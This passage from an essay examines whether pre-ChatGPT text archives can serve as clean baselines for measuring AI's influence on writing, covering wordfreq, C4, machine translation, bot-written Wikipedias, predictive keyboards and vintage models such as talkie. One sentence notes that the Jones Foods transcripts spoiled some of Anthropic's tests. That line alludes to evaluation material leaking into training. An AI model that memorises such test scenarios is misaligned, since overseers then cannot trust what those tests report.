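These collections are useful as baselines for different things. The Wikipedia copy shows how encyclopedia editors wrote just before chatbots became popular, but not how much machine-written text the web already contained. Project Gutenberg shows little about how people wrote in 2022, since so many of its books are a century old. It also keeps growing, so a researcher has to check when each text entered the library as well as when its author died. The code vault mainly records programming, and none of the three shows how people ended their emails in 2022.

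### What wordfreq counted, and why it stopped

Robyn Speer's *wordfreq* is a free software library that estimates how often people use words in more than 40 languages. ConceptNet's *wordfreq*, an early blog post about the project, gives the example of searching for news about the politician John Kasich. A headline with "Kasich" is more likely to be relevant than one with only "John", and a program can work this out if it knows that "Kasich" is the rarer word.

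The library can express frequency on the Zipf scale:

Zipf value = log₁₀(occurrences per billion words)

A word with a value of 3 occurs once per million words, and a word with a value of 6 occurs once per thousand. "The" has a value of 7.73, which means it occurs about 54 times per thousand words.

For English, Speer combined Wikipedia, film subtitles, news, books, web pages, Twitter and Reddit. For each word, the method drops the sources with the highest and lowest frequency and averages the rest, as judges once did in figure skating. This protects against some AI text. Suppose "delve" occurs 5 times per million words in all seven sources, and chatbots then raise it to 50 on the web. The web becomes the highest source, drops out, and the estimate stays at 5. If Wikipedia also rises to 50, only one of the two drops out, and the estimate becomes

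(50 + 5 + 5 + 5 + 5) / 5 = 14

Smaller languages have less protection. Icelandic has only three sources (Wikipedia, subtitles and the web), so dropping the highest and lowest figures leaves one. If AI text inflates a word's frequency on both Wikipedia and the web, the remaining figure will be inflated.

Speer describes wordfreq's data as a snapshot through about 2021, but only the newest parts run that late. The book data dates from 2012, one of the news collections from 2014 and the main subtitle collection from 2018. A researcher who treats wordfreq as a picture of English in 2021 would therefore mistake some changes from the 2010s for changes since ChatGPT.

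Speer ended the updates in September 2024 and explained why in *Why wordfreq will not be updated*. AI-written pages had spoiled the web data, and Speer cites a report that ChatGPT's frequent use of "delve" had increased the word's overall frequency about tenfold. The second reason was reduced access to social media data. X, formerly Twitter, no longer provided its raw feed, and Reddit had replaced its public archives with paid ones, at a price that Speer thinks only OpenAI will pay. ConceptNet's *wordfreq 1.4* had announced Reddit comments as a new source in 2016.

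Speer also no longer wanted to continue. Collecting text in bulk used to be ordinary work for a linguist. Now people suspect, reasonably in Speer's view, that anyone who does it is building a generative model, and Speer did not want to help anyone build one.

The loss of Twitter and Reddit would have damaged wordfreq even if nobody had published a word of AI text. It also makes AI text harder to handle. With five sources left instead of seven, the estimate for "delve" in the example above rises from 14 to

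(50 + 5 + 5) / 3 = 20

A perfect AI detector would solve only one of these problems, since it would not give Speer access to Reddit.

Speer doubts that anyone has reliable information about how people have used language since 2021. That doubt is probably justified for everyday writing in most of wordfreq's languages, but it is too strong for speech, since Yakura and colleagues could still count words in unscripted podcasts.

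People still use the frozen data. In July 2026, code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* listed 38,632 downloads in the previous month, though automatic installations inflate such counts. The data has no entry for words coined after 2021, including "ChatGPT". For numbers that look like years, Speer had to guess which ones would count as the present. Speer treated 2019 to 2039 as equally current and expected to have a better solution by then.

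### Where text differs from steel

AI text spreads more like contaminated scrap steel than like fallout. A steelworks that melts contaminated scrap makes contaminated steel, which later becomes scrap again. AI text is recycled in the same way, but unlike radioactive contamination, it doesn't decay. A chatbot's product review from 2023 will contain the same words in 2043, and so will every copy. No treaty has stopped the production of new AI text either.

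In other respects, text is the easier material. The Indiana's hull has only enough steel for a limited number of rooms, and Utah lost its room when the room went to Richland. Anyone can copy the 2022 Wikipedia for almost nothing, and each copy is as good as the original. Old text therefore becomes scarce only if its owners restrict it or all the copies disappear.

Training a model on an archive can spoil the archive for testing that model, because low perplexity on the old text may then only mean that the model has memorised some of it. The Jones Foods transcripts spoiled some of Anthropic's tests in a similar way. Archives meant for testing models have to stay out of training data, which is hard to ensure for a public collection. Training on an archive doesn't affect its use for counting words, such as how often people wrote "delve" in 2021.

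Testing for contamination is much easier with steel. The makers of the Daya Bay steel could measure one sample before rolling the batch into sheets, because a melt is fairly uniform. In a collection of web pages, an AI-written page may sit between two human ones. Suppose a researcher somehow establishes that 300 randomly chosen pages are all human. If 1 per cent of the collection were AI-written, a result this clean would have a probability of

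0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

A researcher who checks 300 random pages and finds that all of them are human can be fairly confident that the AI share of the collection is below 1 per cent. A collection of a million pages could still contain almost 10,000 AI pages, and the researcher wouldn't know which ones they were. Checking that a page is human is also harder than measuring radiation, because even good AI detectors miss some imitations of human authors.

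Old text goes out of date, unlike old steel, which stops radiation as well as it did in 1941. This is a drawback for training, because a model also has to learn about recent events. Age makes the text useful for measurement, but it also makes causes harder to identify. A comparison of emails from 2021 and 2023 covers two years of ordinary change in the language, while a comparison of emails from 2021 and 2041 will cover twenty. The old emails will still show that sign-offs became warmer, but they will become less useful for telling whether AI was responsible.

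### Old text for training and old text for measurement

The two uses also differ in how much contamination is acceptable. Burden, Chiodo and colleagues suggest in *Model Collapse and the Right to Uncontaminated Human-Generated Data* that data from 2024 may be clean enough for training. But the same data would make a poor baseline for vocabulary, because the use of "delve" in podcasts peaked that year.

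AI developers already have many reasons to buy human text besides its age. In 2026, news reports described AI companies buying used books in bulk. Anthropic had already bought millions of printed books, many of them second-hand, according to a US court ruling from June 2025. It cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away. The judge accepted the scanning of purchased books as fair use, but not the library of pirated copies the company had downloaded earlier, so copyright explains the purchases at least as well as a wish to avoid AI text does. Books are also well edited, and much of what they contain isn't on the web.

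Publishers hope their old archives will be worth money because they contain no AI-generated text. *Why Pre-AI Content Could Become Media's Most Valuable Asset* (2025) argues that a media company's archive records the reporting, language and editorial decisions of a period that nobody can recreate. The essay mentions subscriptions, syndication and licensing as ways to earn money from an archive, but concedes that many of the uses are still unknown. Its argument is a forecast and doesn't show that demand exists.

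Reddit's paid archives are better evidence that buyers value human text, but they don't show that buyers pay extra for text from before 2022. A direct test would compare the prices developers pay for two licences from the same newspaper, one for articles from 2015 to 2021 and one for articles from 2023 onwards, where both grant the same rights and cover about the same number of words. Even then, the newer articles might cost more because they contain recent news.

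Linguists who use the archives for measurement would bring in much less revenue than AI developers, because they need far less text and have small budgets. If publishers set prices with AI companies in mind, as Reddit seems to have done, researchers may lose access to archives that are still intact.

### Whether early holders have an advantage

Burden and colleagues, a group of legal scholars and AI researchers, worry that established developers have an advantage over newcomers. Companies that collected data before 2022 can be nearly certain that it contains no AI text, while newcomers have to collect theirs from a web that the established companies' products are filling with AI text. Email, messaging and spell-checking services hold large amounts of old private writing that no crawler can reach. Successful chatbots also bring in millions of user ratings, which developers can use to improve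 the next model and attract more users.

The part of this argument about old web text looks weak in late 2026. Models kept improving while AI text spread, so a clean web has not been essential so far. Anthropic's own crawl for Claude Opus 5 began only in March 2024, and newcomers can use the older Common Crawl snapshots just as easily as established companies can. Private writing and user ratings do give established companies an advantage, but they would even if the web contained no AI text.

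Burden and colleagues find little in European competition law that would work as a remedy. To force a company to share data, a newcomer would have to prove that the company dominates its market, that withholding the data is abusive, and that the company has no good reason to do it. The company can cite copyright, trade secrets or its users' privacy. Such cases take years, and start-ups that depend on venture capital rarely count on winning one to survive. In 2021 Germany introduced a rule specifically for access to data, but it has yet to prove effective.

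They propose a data trustee instead, an institution that would store the remaining pre-2022 data and keep collecting any new data it could verify as clean. Commercial developers would pay for access, and non-commercial research might get it free. For sensitive data, the trustee could use federated learning, in which the model trains where the data is kept, so the developer never receives a copy.

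A trustee might do more for measurement than for training. Someone who wants to know how often people wrote "Best regards" in 2019 needs only a count, and a count from a large collection exposes very little about any one person. The store itself would still be dangerous. Burden and colleagues point out that, unlike old steel on the seabed, a huge central collection of private writing could leak, or someone could break in and deliberately contaminate it. It would have to remain secure and politically independent for decades.

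### How to prove a date

An archive can serve as a pre-2022 baseline only if people can trust its dates. A file's date stamp is poor evidence, since anyone can change it in seconds.

Cryptographic timestamping gives much stronger proof. A program calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short string of characters that changes completely if someone alters a single comma. The archivist then publishes the fingerprint where nobody can alter it, such as in a printed newspaper. Anyone can later recalculate the fingerprint, and if it matches the published one, the file existed by the day the newspaper came out.

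An archivist can publish a single fingerprint that covers a million files. A program fingerprints each file, joins the fingerprints in pairs, fingerprints each pair, and repeats until only one is left. This takes 20 rounds because 2²⁰ is just over a million. To prove that a particular file was in the archive, one needs the file and 20 of the other fingerprints.

The method has existed for a long time. Gwern, in *'Internet archiving' directory*, lists a 2015 essay on an easy way to timestamp files. But few people had a reason to use it on ordinary writing, and timestamps can't be backdated. When Graham-Cumming posted his catalogue on the forum Hacker News as jgrahamc, one commenter wished people had timestamped all available data in about 2015. A fingerprint published in December 2026 proves only that a file existed by then. That would still help researchers in 2040, who may want to know how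 people wrote before some later change.

For most old text, the best available proof of age is a copy that someone independent saved at the time. Common Crawl and the Internet Archive recorded when they saved each page, so a page in a 2021 snapshot must have existed by then, even if it states no date. The snapshot gives the latest date on which someone could have written the page, which is all a researcher needs to show that it is older than ChatGPT. Showing that a page is new, as Pew Research Center needed to do, is harder because it requires the earliest possible date, and most pages don't give one.

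Copies in several places are safer than one, because a forger would have to alter them all. Printed books are good evidence because libraries hold other copies and old paper is hard to fake in bulk. A company that scans a rare book and discards it may destroy the best proof of the scan's age. Paper or a fingerprint proves only that the text existed before chatbots were widely available, not that a person wrote it.

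### Edits, deletions and paywalls

A web page first published in 2019 may contain sentences written in 2025. In a podcast from KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, the hosts describe a public web page from which someone had removed every mention of trans people and the resources for them. The page still linked to the Trevor Project, but now described it as an organisation for "LGB youth". The hosts add that officials softened the language of pages about climate change during Donald Trump's first term.

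If a web page has been edited since it was published, a researcher who treated the current version as a sample of writing from its original year would get the wrong vocabulary, even if no AI was involved. Wikipedia partly avoids this problem by keeping dated earlier versions of its articles. For most other sites, researchers depend on an outside archive having saved the page before the edit.

Deletion distorts a collection if some kinds of page are more likely to disappear than others. Suppose a website had 1,000 pages in 2019, of which 100 contained a certain phrase. The owner later finds the phrase embarrassing and deletes 80 of those pages, along with 420 others. The phrase now appears on 20 of the remaining 500 pages, or 4 per cent instead of 10, so a researcher who has only those pages would underestimate how common it was in 2019. The surviving pages are all human-written and correctly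 dated, so neither an AI detector nor a check of the dates would reveal the error.

Paywalls mostly affect future archives. Fagan's *Training Data Governance* (2026) describes how AI-generated summaries in search results reduce visits to the websites they draw on. The sites lose income and respond with paywalls, technical restrictions and lawsuits. Their old articles may survive in earlier crawls, but their new ones might not be archived at all, since a site that blocks every crawler to keep out AI companies also blocks archivists. Cheap AI articles will stay open because their owners want as many visitors as possible. An archive of the open web from 2026 could therefore contain many of these articles and very little paywalled journalism.

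## Was the web clean before ChatGPT?

Even text that is known to predate ChatGPT may not be purely human. Programs had been translating, scanning and writing web pages for years, and search engines and phone keyboards had influenced what people typed.

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is one of the best-documented collections from that time. It consists of English pages from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot, and Google used it to train T5 and the Switch Transformer, two of the largest English language models of their day. "Clean" refers to filters that removed lines without closing punctuation, pages with fewer than five sentences, pages to which a program assigned less than a 99 per cent probability of being English, and pages with any word from a list of "bad" words. The filters left 365 million of the original 1.1 billion pages.

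Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, examined what these filters had let through. Google's patent search, which translates foreign patents into English by machine, supplied more text than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, such as those of Japan and China. That share is an upper limit on machine translations, since many of these offices also accept an English version. Many older patents existed only on paper, so software had to read the scanned pages, and such software misspells some words and misses others. Some patents were scanned and then machine-translated.

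By the researchers' counts, about 9,600 of the 90,700 patents came from those offices. Those 9,600 are only 26 of every million pages in C4, but they make up a larger share of the text because patents are long. C4 therefore contained machine-made text, but the patents can't be used to work out how much, because Dodge and colleagues looked for it only on this one site and other sites also published machine translations.

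### Machine translation across the web

In *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024) searched for translations in Common Crawl snapshots of the web from December 2017 to February 2020 by matching sentences with the same meaning across 90 languages. They found that 9.4 per cent of the English sentences and 17.5 per cent of the French ones had a translation somewhere in the collection. Any particular one of these sentences may be an original or a person's translation rather than a machine's.

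The main evidence that machines produced the translations is that quality fell as the number of languages rose. On an automatic quality scale, translations of sentences that existed in only two languages averaged 74.5, and those of sentences in eight or more averaged 68.3. The study's figure of 57.1 per cent is the share of translated sentences that existed in at least three languages, not the share of the web that machines had written.

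Smaller languages were the most affected. A translated sentence in one of the ten largest languages existed in 4.0 languages on average, compared with 8.6 for the ten smallest. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation made up a large part of all web text in smaller languages. This is plausible, but they could not calculate the translated share for the 36 smallest languages in their collection. Crawlers also follow links from a page to its translations, so they may find more translated pages than a random sample of the web would contain.

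The sentences that existed in many languages were also shorter and more predictable, and 40 per cent of them were conversation or opinion, compared with 23 per cent of those in two languages. When the researchers searched for 100 of these, most came from articles that took no expertise to write, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or six tips for new boat owners. They think publishers produced the articles in English to earn money from advertisements, then had machines translate them to earn more.

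Articles that depend on advertising need visitors, many of whom come from search engines, so their writers have a reason to use and repeat the phrases people search for. The English originals showed no sign of translation, so people probably wrote them, but ranking software may have influenced the wording. A date or an AI detector wouldn't reveal that influence, and it is unclear how much of the web was written this way.

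Even the training loop, in which models learn from machine output, is older than ChatGPT. Free translation programs appeared online in late 1997, around the time researchers began collecting translations from the web to train new programs. LASER, a tool for finding matching sentences, rated machine translations as closer to the original than professional human ones, by about one to four points out of 100. A developer who used it to select training data could therefore favour machine output without meaning to.

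### Six million articles by a bot

Cebuano, a language of the Philippines with about 20 million speakers, has the second-largest Wikipedia, after English. The Cebuano edition has more than 6.1 million articles but only about 245 active users. Programs created nearly all of the articles, and one program, Lsjbot, created most of them. Its author, Sverker Johansson, is not fluent in Cebuano, though his wife is a native speaker.

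Lsjbot puts facts from databases into short articles with a standard form, mostly about species and places, without using a language model. Cebuano Wikipedia grew from about 30,000 articles at the end of 2012, when the bot started work there, to five million by August 2017. Editors found grammatical and factual errors in many of the articles, and there were far too few people to correct them all.

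A copy of the Cebuano Wikipedia from August 2022 would contain practically no chatbot text, but it would be a poor guide to how Cebuano speakers write, because most of its words came from one man's templates. The Greenlandic Wikipedia also had few native authors, though the outsiders who wrote for it used machine translation.

### Captions written with a predictive keyboard

People also wrote with the help of language models before 2022, often without thinking of it as AI. Phones suggested the next word by default, and Gmail had begun to suggest whole phrases. *Predictive Text Encourages Predictable Writing* (Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos, 2020) tested how such suggestions affect what people write. In the study, 109 people each captioned 12 pictures using a phone keyboard. For a third of the captions, the keyboard always showed three suggested words. For another third, it showed them only when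 its confidence in them was fairly high, and for the rest it showed none.

The researchers counted a word as predictable if the keyboard would have suggested it before the writer typed its first letter, even if the suggestions were hidden. This let them compare all the captions by the same standard.

| Suggestions | Words per caption | Unpredictable words | Predictable share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never shown | 14.6 | 6.7 | 55% |
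| Always shown | 13.9 | 5.5 | 61% |
| Shown only when confident | 13.4 | 5.8 | 57% |

With suggestions always visible, people used about one fewer unpredictable word, a fall of 17 per cent. They might write "man" instead of "hitter", for example. Arnold and colleagues suspect that the keyboard also led people to skip words. Someone about to type "a green tennis court" might see "tennis" suggested, tap it, and leave out "green". Of the captions written without suggestions, 69 per cent had at least one place where the keyboard would have suggested the word after next.

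This is a small loss of variance, because the less expected words were the first to disappear. Arnold's dissertation (2020) also reports that people wrote more positive text when phrase suggestions leaned positive. Both effects resemble what researchers later found with chatbots. The researchers used their own keyboard, trained on picture captions, and don't claim that commercial keyboards had effects of the same size. But much of the writing in any archive from 2021 probably comes from phones with suggestions switched on.

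### Whose writing the archive holds

Even the text that people wrote themselves is a poor sample of humanity. Dodge and colleagues found that 51 per cent of C4's pages were on servers in the United States. C4 had about 340 pages from India and three from Nigeria for every 10,000 from the United States, though both countries have many millions of English speakers. The true gap is probably smaller, because a Nigerian site may use an American server.

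The list of "bad" words made the sample narrower. Programmers had drawn it up to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions. Applied to C4, it removed 8 per cent of the pages but 21 per cent of the text, so the removed pages were on average more than three times as long as those it kept. A longer page is more likely to contain a listed word, whatever its subject. In a sample of the removed pages, only 31 per cent belonged to groups whose content was mostly sexual. Others were about medicine, law or politics.

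Dodge and colleagues also used a program that estimates which variety of English a text is in. The list had removed 42 per cent of the pages in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2 per cent of those in White-aligned English. African American English made up 0.07 per cent of what was left. This implies a share of about 0.11 per cent before the filter, so the list made an existing shortage worse. However, the program was trained on tweets and may not recognise a dialect in edited prose. It would also classify a Black author's standard English as White-aligned.

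A "human baseline" from such a corpus includes only some people's writing, and the choice of people can change the result. In C4, 73.2 per cent of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs with the word "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7 per cent for "Arab". The gap was 4.5 percentage points in *New York Times* articles and zero in Al Jazeera articles. A researcher studying whether AI has changed how people write about Arabs will therefore start from a different figure with each source.

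A change in whose writing an archive includes can also look like a change in how people write. Suppose a twentieth of an email archive comes from a branch office where 40 per cent of emails end in "Yours faithfully", while the rate elsewhere is 10 per cent. The rate for the whole archive is 11.5 per cent. If the branch supplies a fifth of a later archive, the overall rate rises to 16 per cent, although nobody has changed their habits. The researcher therefore has to compare each office's emails with earlier emails from the same office.

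### No culture was ever pure

Better collecting could reduce these faults in the record. A deeper objection is that no uninfluenced culture ever existed to record.

In *The Case for Contamination*, the philosopher Appiah (2006) argues that living cultures never start out pure and change "from one mixture to a new mixture". One of his examples from Kumasi, the city in Ghana where he grew up, is kente cloth. Many people regard it as the traditional dress of the Asante, though its silk always came from Asia through European traders. The traditional dress of Herero women in Namibia likewise derives from the clothes of nineteenth-century German missionaries. Appiah asks anyone who rejects a new influence for the sake of an older culture how far back one must go. He uses "contamination" as praise, though it was originally a Roman term for the way the playwright Terence combined several Greek plays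 into a Latin one.

This shows that a custom's age is no reason for keeping it. If people who can afford kente prefer T-shirts, Appiah sees no ground for anyone else to object, but he thinks it a serious problem if they want kente and can't afford it. He also distinguishes preserving cultures from preserving what they have produced, such as old films, manuscripts and recordings of oral stories, which he calls undeniably valuable. An archive of web text is in the same category as the films and manuscripts.

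In *Europe and the People without History*, the anthropologist Wolf objects to treating cultures as separate things. He thinks scholars had come to see them as billiard balls that collide but stay whole. He points to sites of the Onondaga, an Iroquois people, where almost nothing except the pipes was native-made by 1670. Influence also ran the other way, as Iroquois demand for scarlet and blue cloth reached the weavers of Gloucestershire. The New York Review of Books quotes his view that "if there were any isolated societies, they were but temporary phenomena." Anyone who wants to measure the effect of AI faces a similar problem, because people who don't use chatbots may still be in contact with people who do.

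*The Invention of Tradition* (Hobsbawm and Ranger, 1983) shows that customs that seem ancient can be recent. It defines an invented tradition as a set of ritual or symbolic practices that teaches values through repetition and suggests a largely artificial link with the past. The British monarch's Christmas broadcast, for example, began only in 1932. Standard national languages are also often recent constructions, and the Flemish taught in Belgian schools differs from what Flemish grandmothers spoke to their children. A researcher who treated an official language as a people's natural speech would be measuring later changes against the result of an earlier reform.

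The book distinguishes invented traditions from genuine ones that people have kept alive and adapted. It also depends on dated records, because nobody could call the Christmas broadcast recent without knowing when it began. Wolf's evidence depends on dating too, since archaeologists could see European goods replacing Iroquois ones because they could date the sites and tell the goods apart. The case against cultural purity therefore relies on comparisons with a baseline.

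### An earlier blood test

A patient whose liver was never perfectly healthy starts a new drug. A blood test from the week before shows an enzyme level of 60, above the laboratory's upper limit of 40 for healthy people. Six weeks later the level is 180. The earlier test is useful because it came before the drug, even though it doesn't show a healthy liver.

A text baseline likewise needs to be independent of the influence in question, but it need not be free of every other influence. Let H be how often a word would occur without any machine influence, M the effect of older machines, and A the effect of modern AI. If the effects simply add up, then

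before = H + M

after = H′ + M′ + A

after − before = A + (M′ − M) + (H′ − H)

where the dashes mark later values. A pure baseline would need M to be zero. For the comparison, it is enough that M and H stayed the same, or that the researcher can estimate how much they changed. Nobody has to know what H was. The estimates of AI text on the web use much the same logic when they correct for the 1.1 per cent of .com pages that Pew's detector flagged in 2021 and 2022.

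The Cebuano Wikipedia shows when a before-and-after comparison works and when it doesn't. It passed six million articles in October 2021 and has grown by only about 2 per cent since, so comparing its text from then and now would largely cancel out the bot's text. Comparing 2012 with 2017 would show an enormous change in the language of the articles, even though no chatbot was involved. Machine-written text does little harm to the comparison if the amount stays constant, but growth in it can be mistaken for the effect under study.

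Even a constant share of machine-written text makes a real change in human writing harder to see. Suppose people wrote one in 100 Wikipedia articles, and a phrase found only in their articles spreads from 10 to 20 per cent of them. Across all articles, the share rises only from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent. A researcher would do better to separate out the human articles first. Wikipedia makes this fairly easy because it records which account created each article, but most of the web has no such record.

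Predictive keyboards are a harder case because they do some of the same things as chatbots. Suppose predictable words make up 55 per cent of captions written without suggestions and 61 per cent of those written on a phone with suggestions always on, and chatbots then raise the share to 65 per cent. That is a rise of 10 percentage points from the first baseline but only four from the second. The four-point rise measures what chatbots added to the effect of keyboards, and a researcher who took it for the whole effect of language models on writing would underestimate that effect by more than half.

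Whether a baseline is independent also depends on the question. Text from 2021 is a good baseline for the effect of ChatGPT, but a poor one for the effect of search engines, which had been ranking certain kinds of page higher for two decades. Measuring the influence of free online machine translation would require text from before late 1997. The phrase "pre-2022 data" wrongly suggests that one date works for every purpose. Even for language models the date is inexact, since people could already generate text with GPT-2 in 2019.

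### Which claims survive

The claim that writing changed measurably after 2022 holds even though earlier text was not purely human. For example, "delves" came to appear in biomedical abstracts 28 times as often as expected. Many researchers presumably used spellcheckers or translation programs on their 2021 abstracts, but those tools could explain the jump only if their effect on this word had grown enormously in two years, just as ChatGPT arrived.

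A baseline alone can't show that AI caused a change. A before-and-after comparison can't separate AI's effect from that of anything else that changed at the same time, just as it can't separate a drug's effect from alcohol's if a patient started both in the same week. The mixture of comparison words that Yakura and colleagues used for "delve" helps with this problem, and it works even with an impure archive, provided that the older influences affected those words and "delve" alike.

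The claims that earlier writing was authentic and that people ought to restore it are unjustified. Scientists whose first language isn't English now use AI-favoured words almost as often as native speakers do. Researchers can use an archive to establish that this is new, but not whether science has lost a variety of English or these scientists have been freed from an unfair burden.

Appiah's argument suggests a different standard, whether people chose the change. This would count equally against pushing AI suggestions on writers who don't want them and forbidding them to writers who do. But the standard is hard to apply to habits people don't notice. Most participants in the picture-guessing experiment never noticed the chatbot's choice of words, so they had no chance to refuse it.

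### Print, broadcasting and search

If AI is just the latest in a long series of influences, the history of the earlier ones may be reassuring. Stuff (2026) argues for this continuity in an article on predictive writing tools, on the grounds that all writers are influenced by something and that everything from the quill pen to the word processor has changed how people express themselves. Broadcasting could also spread a local custom, and Hobsbawm and Ranger mention that radio turned the carol service of one Cambridge college into a national tradition.

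The best evidence on this side concerns television. According to Appiah, researchers who talked to viewers of American programmes found that people took what suited them, whereas critics such as Herbert Schiller had expected the programmes to impose American values on the rest of the world. Dutch viewers of *Dallas*, a series about a rich oil family, saw a reminder that money and power don't protect anyone from tragedy. A Zulu student who watched *Days of Our Lives* decided that he should be able to talk to his father as a friend, but rejected the American habit of putting old people in homes. Similar selectiveness may explain why the use of "delve" in podcasts later fell.

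However, the student knew he was watching an American programme and could compare it with his own life. A chatbot's suggestion arrives in the middle of the writer's own sentence and then appears under the writer's name. Stuff, despite its point about the quill pen, regards predictive tools as a direct threat to creativity because they suggest such standardised wording. Unlike a printing press, which can only copy what somebody has written, a chatbot produces new text on any subject, and developers train later models on some of that text. Culture can then spread with less help from people, which worries Kulveit and colleagues.

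Each of these features existed separately before ChatGPT. Predictive keyboards supplied words for people's sentences, translation programs could learn from their own output, and Lsjbot published millions of articles that hardly any Cebuano speakers had written or checked. But Lsjbot could not write a letter of condolence, and it did not learn from its own articles. Modern chatbots combine these features across almost every kind of writing. A baseline can measure the effect whether or not one calls that a difference in kind.

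The history of television offers only limited reassurance. Viewers of *Dallas* resisted a message they could see was foreign. Their example is a good guide to how people will respond to AI habits they have learned to recognise, but a poor guide to how they will respond to wording they take to be their own.

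## Models trained only on old text, and the cost of anchoring

A vintage model is a language model trained only on text from before a chosen year. If that year is early enough, the training data should contain nothing influenced by a chatbot, a predictive keyboard or a search engine. Most people who build such models want to keep out hindsight rather than AI text. Their work also shows what developers would gain and lose by anchoring, which is keeping new models close to a fixed body of older human text to limit drift.

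### Ranke-4B and talkie

Economic historians in Zurich built Ranke-4B, named after Leopold von Ranke, the nineteenth-century historian who wanted to show the past as it actually was. The model has 4 billion parameters and was trained on 80 billion tokens, according to *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper about a Polish vintage model. The project page, as quoted in the Hacker News discussion *History LLMs*, lists versions with training data ending in 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946.

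*History LLMs*, an essay on the project by Göttlich, Loibner and Voth, explains that a historian studying the Munich Agreement of 1938 can't forget the war that followed, and that no prompt can remove that knowledge from a modern model. They want a model that reproduces what people believed while the outcome was still open, so that researchers can extend measures of attitudes into the past. They also report a warning from the workshop they organised that such a model condenses whichever archives happened to survive and get digitised.

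The other, larger example is talkie, a model with 13 billion parameters that Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe in *Introducing talkie*. It was trained on 260 billion tokens of English books, newspapers, journals, patents and court decisions. The text stops at the end of 1930 because of American copyright law. The researchers want to find out how far a model can get beyond its training data, for example whether it could arrive at an invention made after 1930, or learn to program from a few examples. So far talkie has written only very simple programs. Given a function that encodes a message by shifting letters forward, it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus.

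Levine and colleagues have another reason for training a model only on old text. All current models learned from the web, either directly or through other models' output, so nobody knows how much of what researchers believe about language models reflects the web rather than language models in general. A model trained on a different source gives them a baseline for comparison.

To measure how training on old text affects performance, talkie's developers trained a "modern twin" on recent web pages, using the same architecture and the same amount of computing. The model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin to other researchers for controlled comparisons. On average, talkie does worse than the twin. About half of the difference disappears once the researchers remove questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930, and the two models perform similarly on basic language understanding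 and arithmetic.

Transcription errors probably explain some of the rest. All the text had to be transcribed from paper. For a given amount of computing, a model trained on conventional machine transcriptions reached 30 per cent of the performance of one trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Cleaning the machine transcriptions with simple rules raised this to about 70 per cent.

In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) tested talkie alongside their own vintage model, TypewriterLM, and two modern models. Random guessing would score about 25 per cent on both tests.

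| Model | Text up to | Parameters | Easy science questions | Everyday scenes, choosing the ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 43.3% | 36.1% |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 55.8% | 49.8% |
| GPT-2 XL | 2019 | 1.6 billion | 50.8% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | 77.4% | 65.9% |

So talkie performs about as well as a 2019 model an eighth of its size, and far worse than a 2025 model less than a third of its size. More text would help, and in April 2026 Levine and colleagues estimated that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text, which they thought enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. They also want to add other languages, but some of these have much less historical text available. The Polish corpus behind *Wieszcz-XIX*, for example, contains 3.1 billion words.

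### How later knowledge gets in

Keeping the future out of a training set turns out to be hard, even with text that is a century old.

Wrong dates are one reason later text gets into the training data. A library record for a journal may give the year the series began, so a volume from 1964 can pass as older than 1913. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's answers about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 and the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 to volumes misdated in this way. In *History LLMs*, a Hacker News thread started by iamwil in 2025, Göttlich wrote that the Ranke-4B team drops texts from sources with doubtful dates and uses the latest date where several are possible. This is safer but also excludes usable text. If the record for an 1890 novel also gives the date of a 1920 reprint, the novel is left out of the 1913 model's training data.

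Copies of old books also contain newer text. Publishers add introductions and footnotes to reprints, and libraries add stamps and catalogue numbers. A vintage model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 still produced the words "Digitized by Google". Modern AI transcription can make this worse. Levine and colleagues found that it is more accurate than the older software but tends to insert modern facts that were never on the page.

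Talkie's developers filtered its corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic word sequences, but it missed some. An earlier version of the model, with 7 billion parameters, could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The current version can give some details about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

Post-training is the third way modern influence can enter. Nobody in 1930 wrote conversations with a chatbot, so old text has no examples that teach a model to be one. Levine and colleagues first made questions and answers from texts with a regular structure, such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopaedias. But then they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade talkie's replies, and trained talkie further on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6. Its average grade for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4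 out of 5. After this process, the earlier version also answered in lists, like a web article. The chat version of talkie is therefore compromised as a source independent of AI in a way that the version without post-training is not.

Ranke-4B may have a similar weakness. Its makers try to change the judgements it learned in pre-training as little as possible, but in the *History LLMs* discussion, a reader of the project's notes summarised their method as using GPT-5 and being careful.

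Luo and colleagues set a stricter rule. Every word in an example answer had to occur in the pre-1913 passage it was based on, apart from a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program discarded any answer that broke the rule. Even so, Claude Opus wrote the questions for the first thousand examples, and a language model ranked the candidates. The rule reduced performance surprisingly little. TypewriterLM won 46.5 per cent of comparisons with GPT-1900, a smaller vintage model trained on a modern model's freely written answers.

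### Testing for hindsight

One test for leaks measures how much a description of an event surprises the model:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes)

If a model's training text contained nothing like an event, the model gives the event's description a low probability, which means a high surprise score. Levine and colleagues measured surprise for almost 5,000 events from a *New York Times* feature. It rose for events after 1930, most steeply for those in the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues found a similar rise around the training cut-offs of several vintage models, but none for a modern Llama model.

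An average like this can show that a cut-off is broadly real, but a few leaked facts barely change it. Luo and colleagues therefore also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The chat version of talkie gave correct information about 53.3 per cent of the events before its cut-off and 0.9 per cent of the 1,025 after it. When the answer also had to include the right year, the figures were 34.5 per cent and zero.

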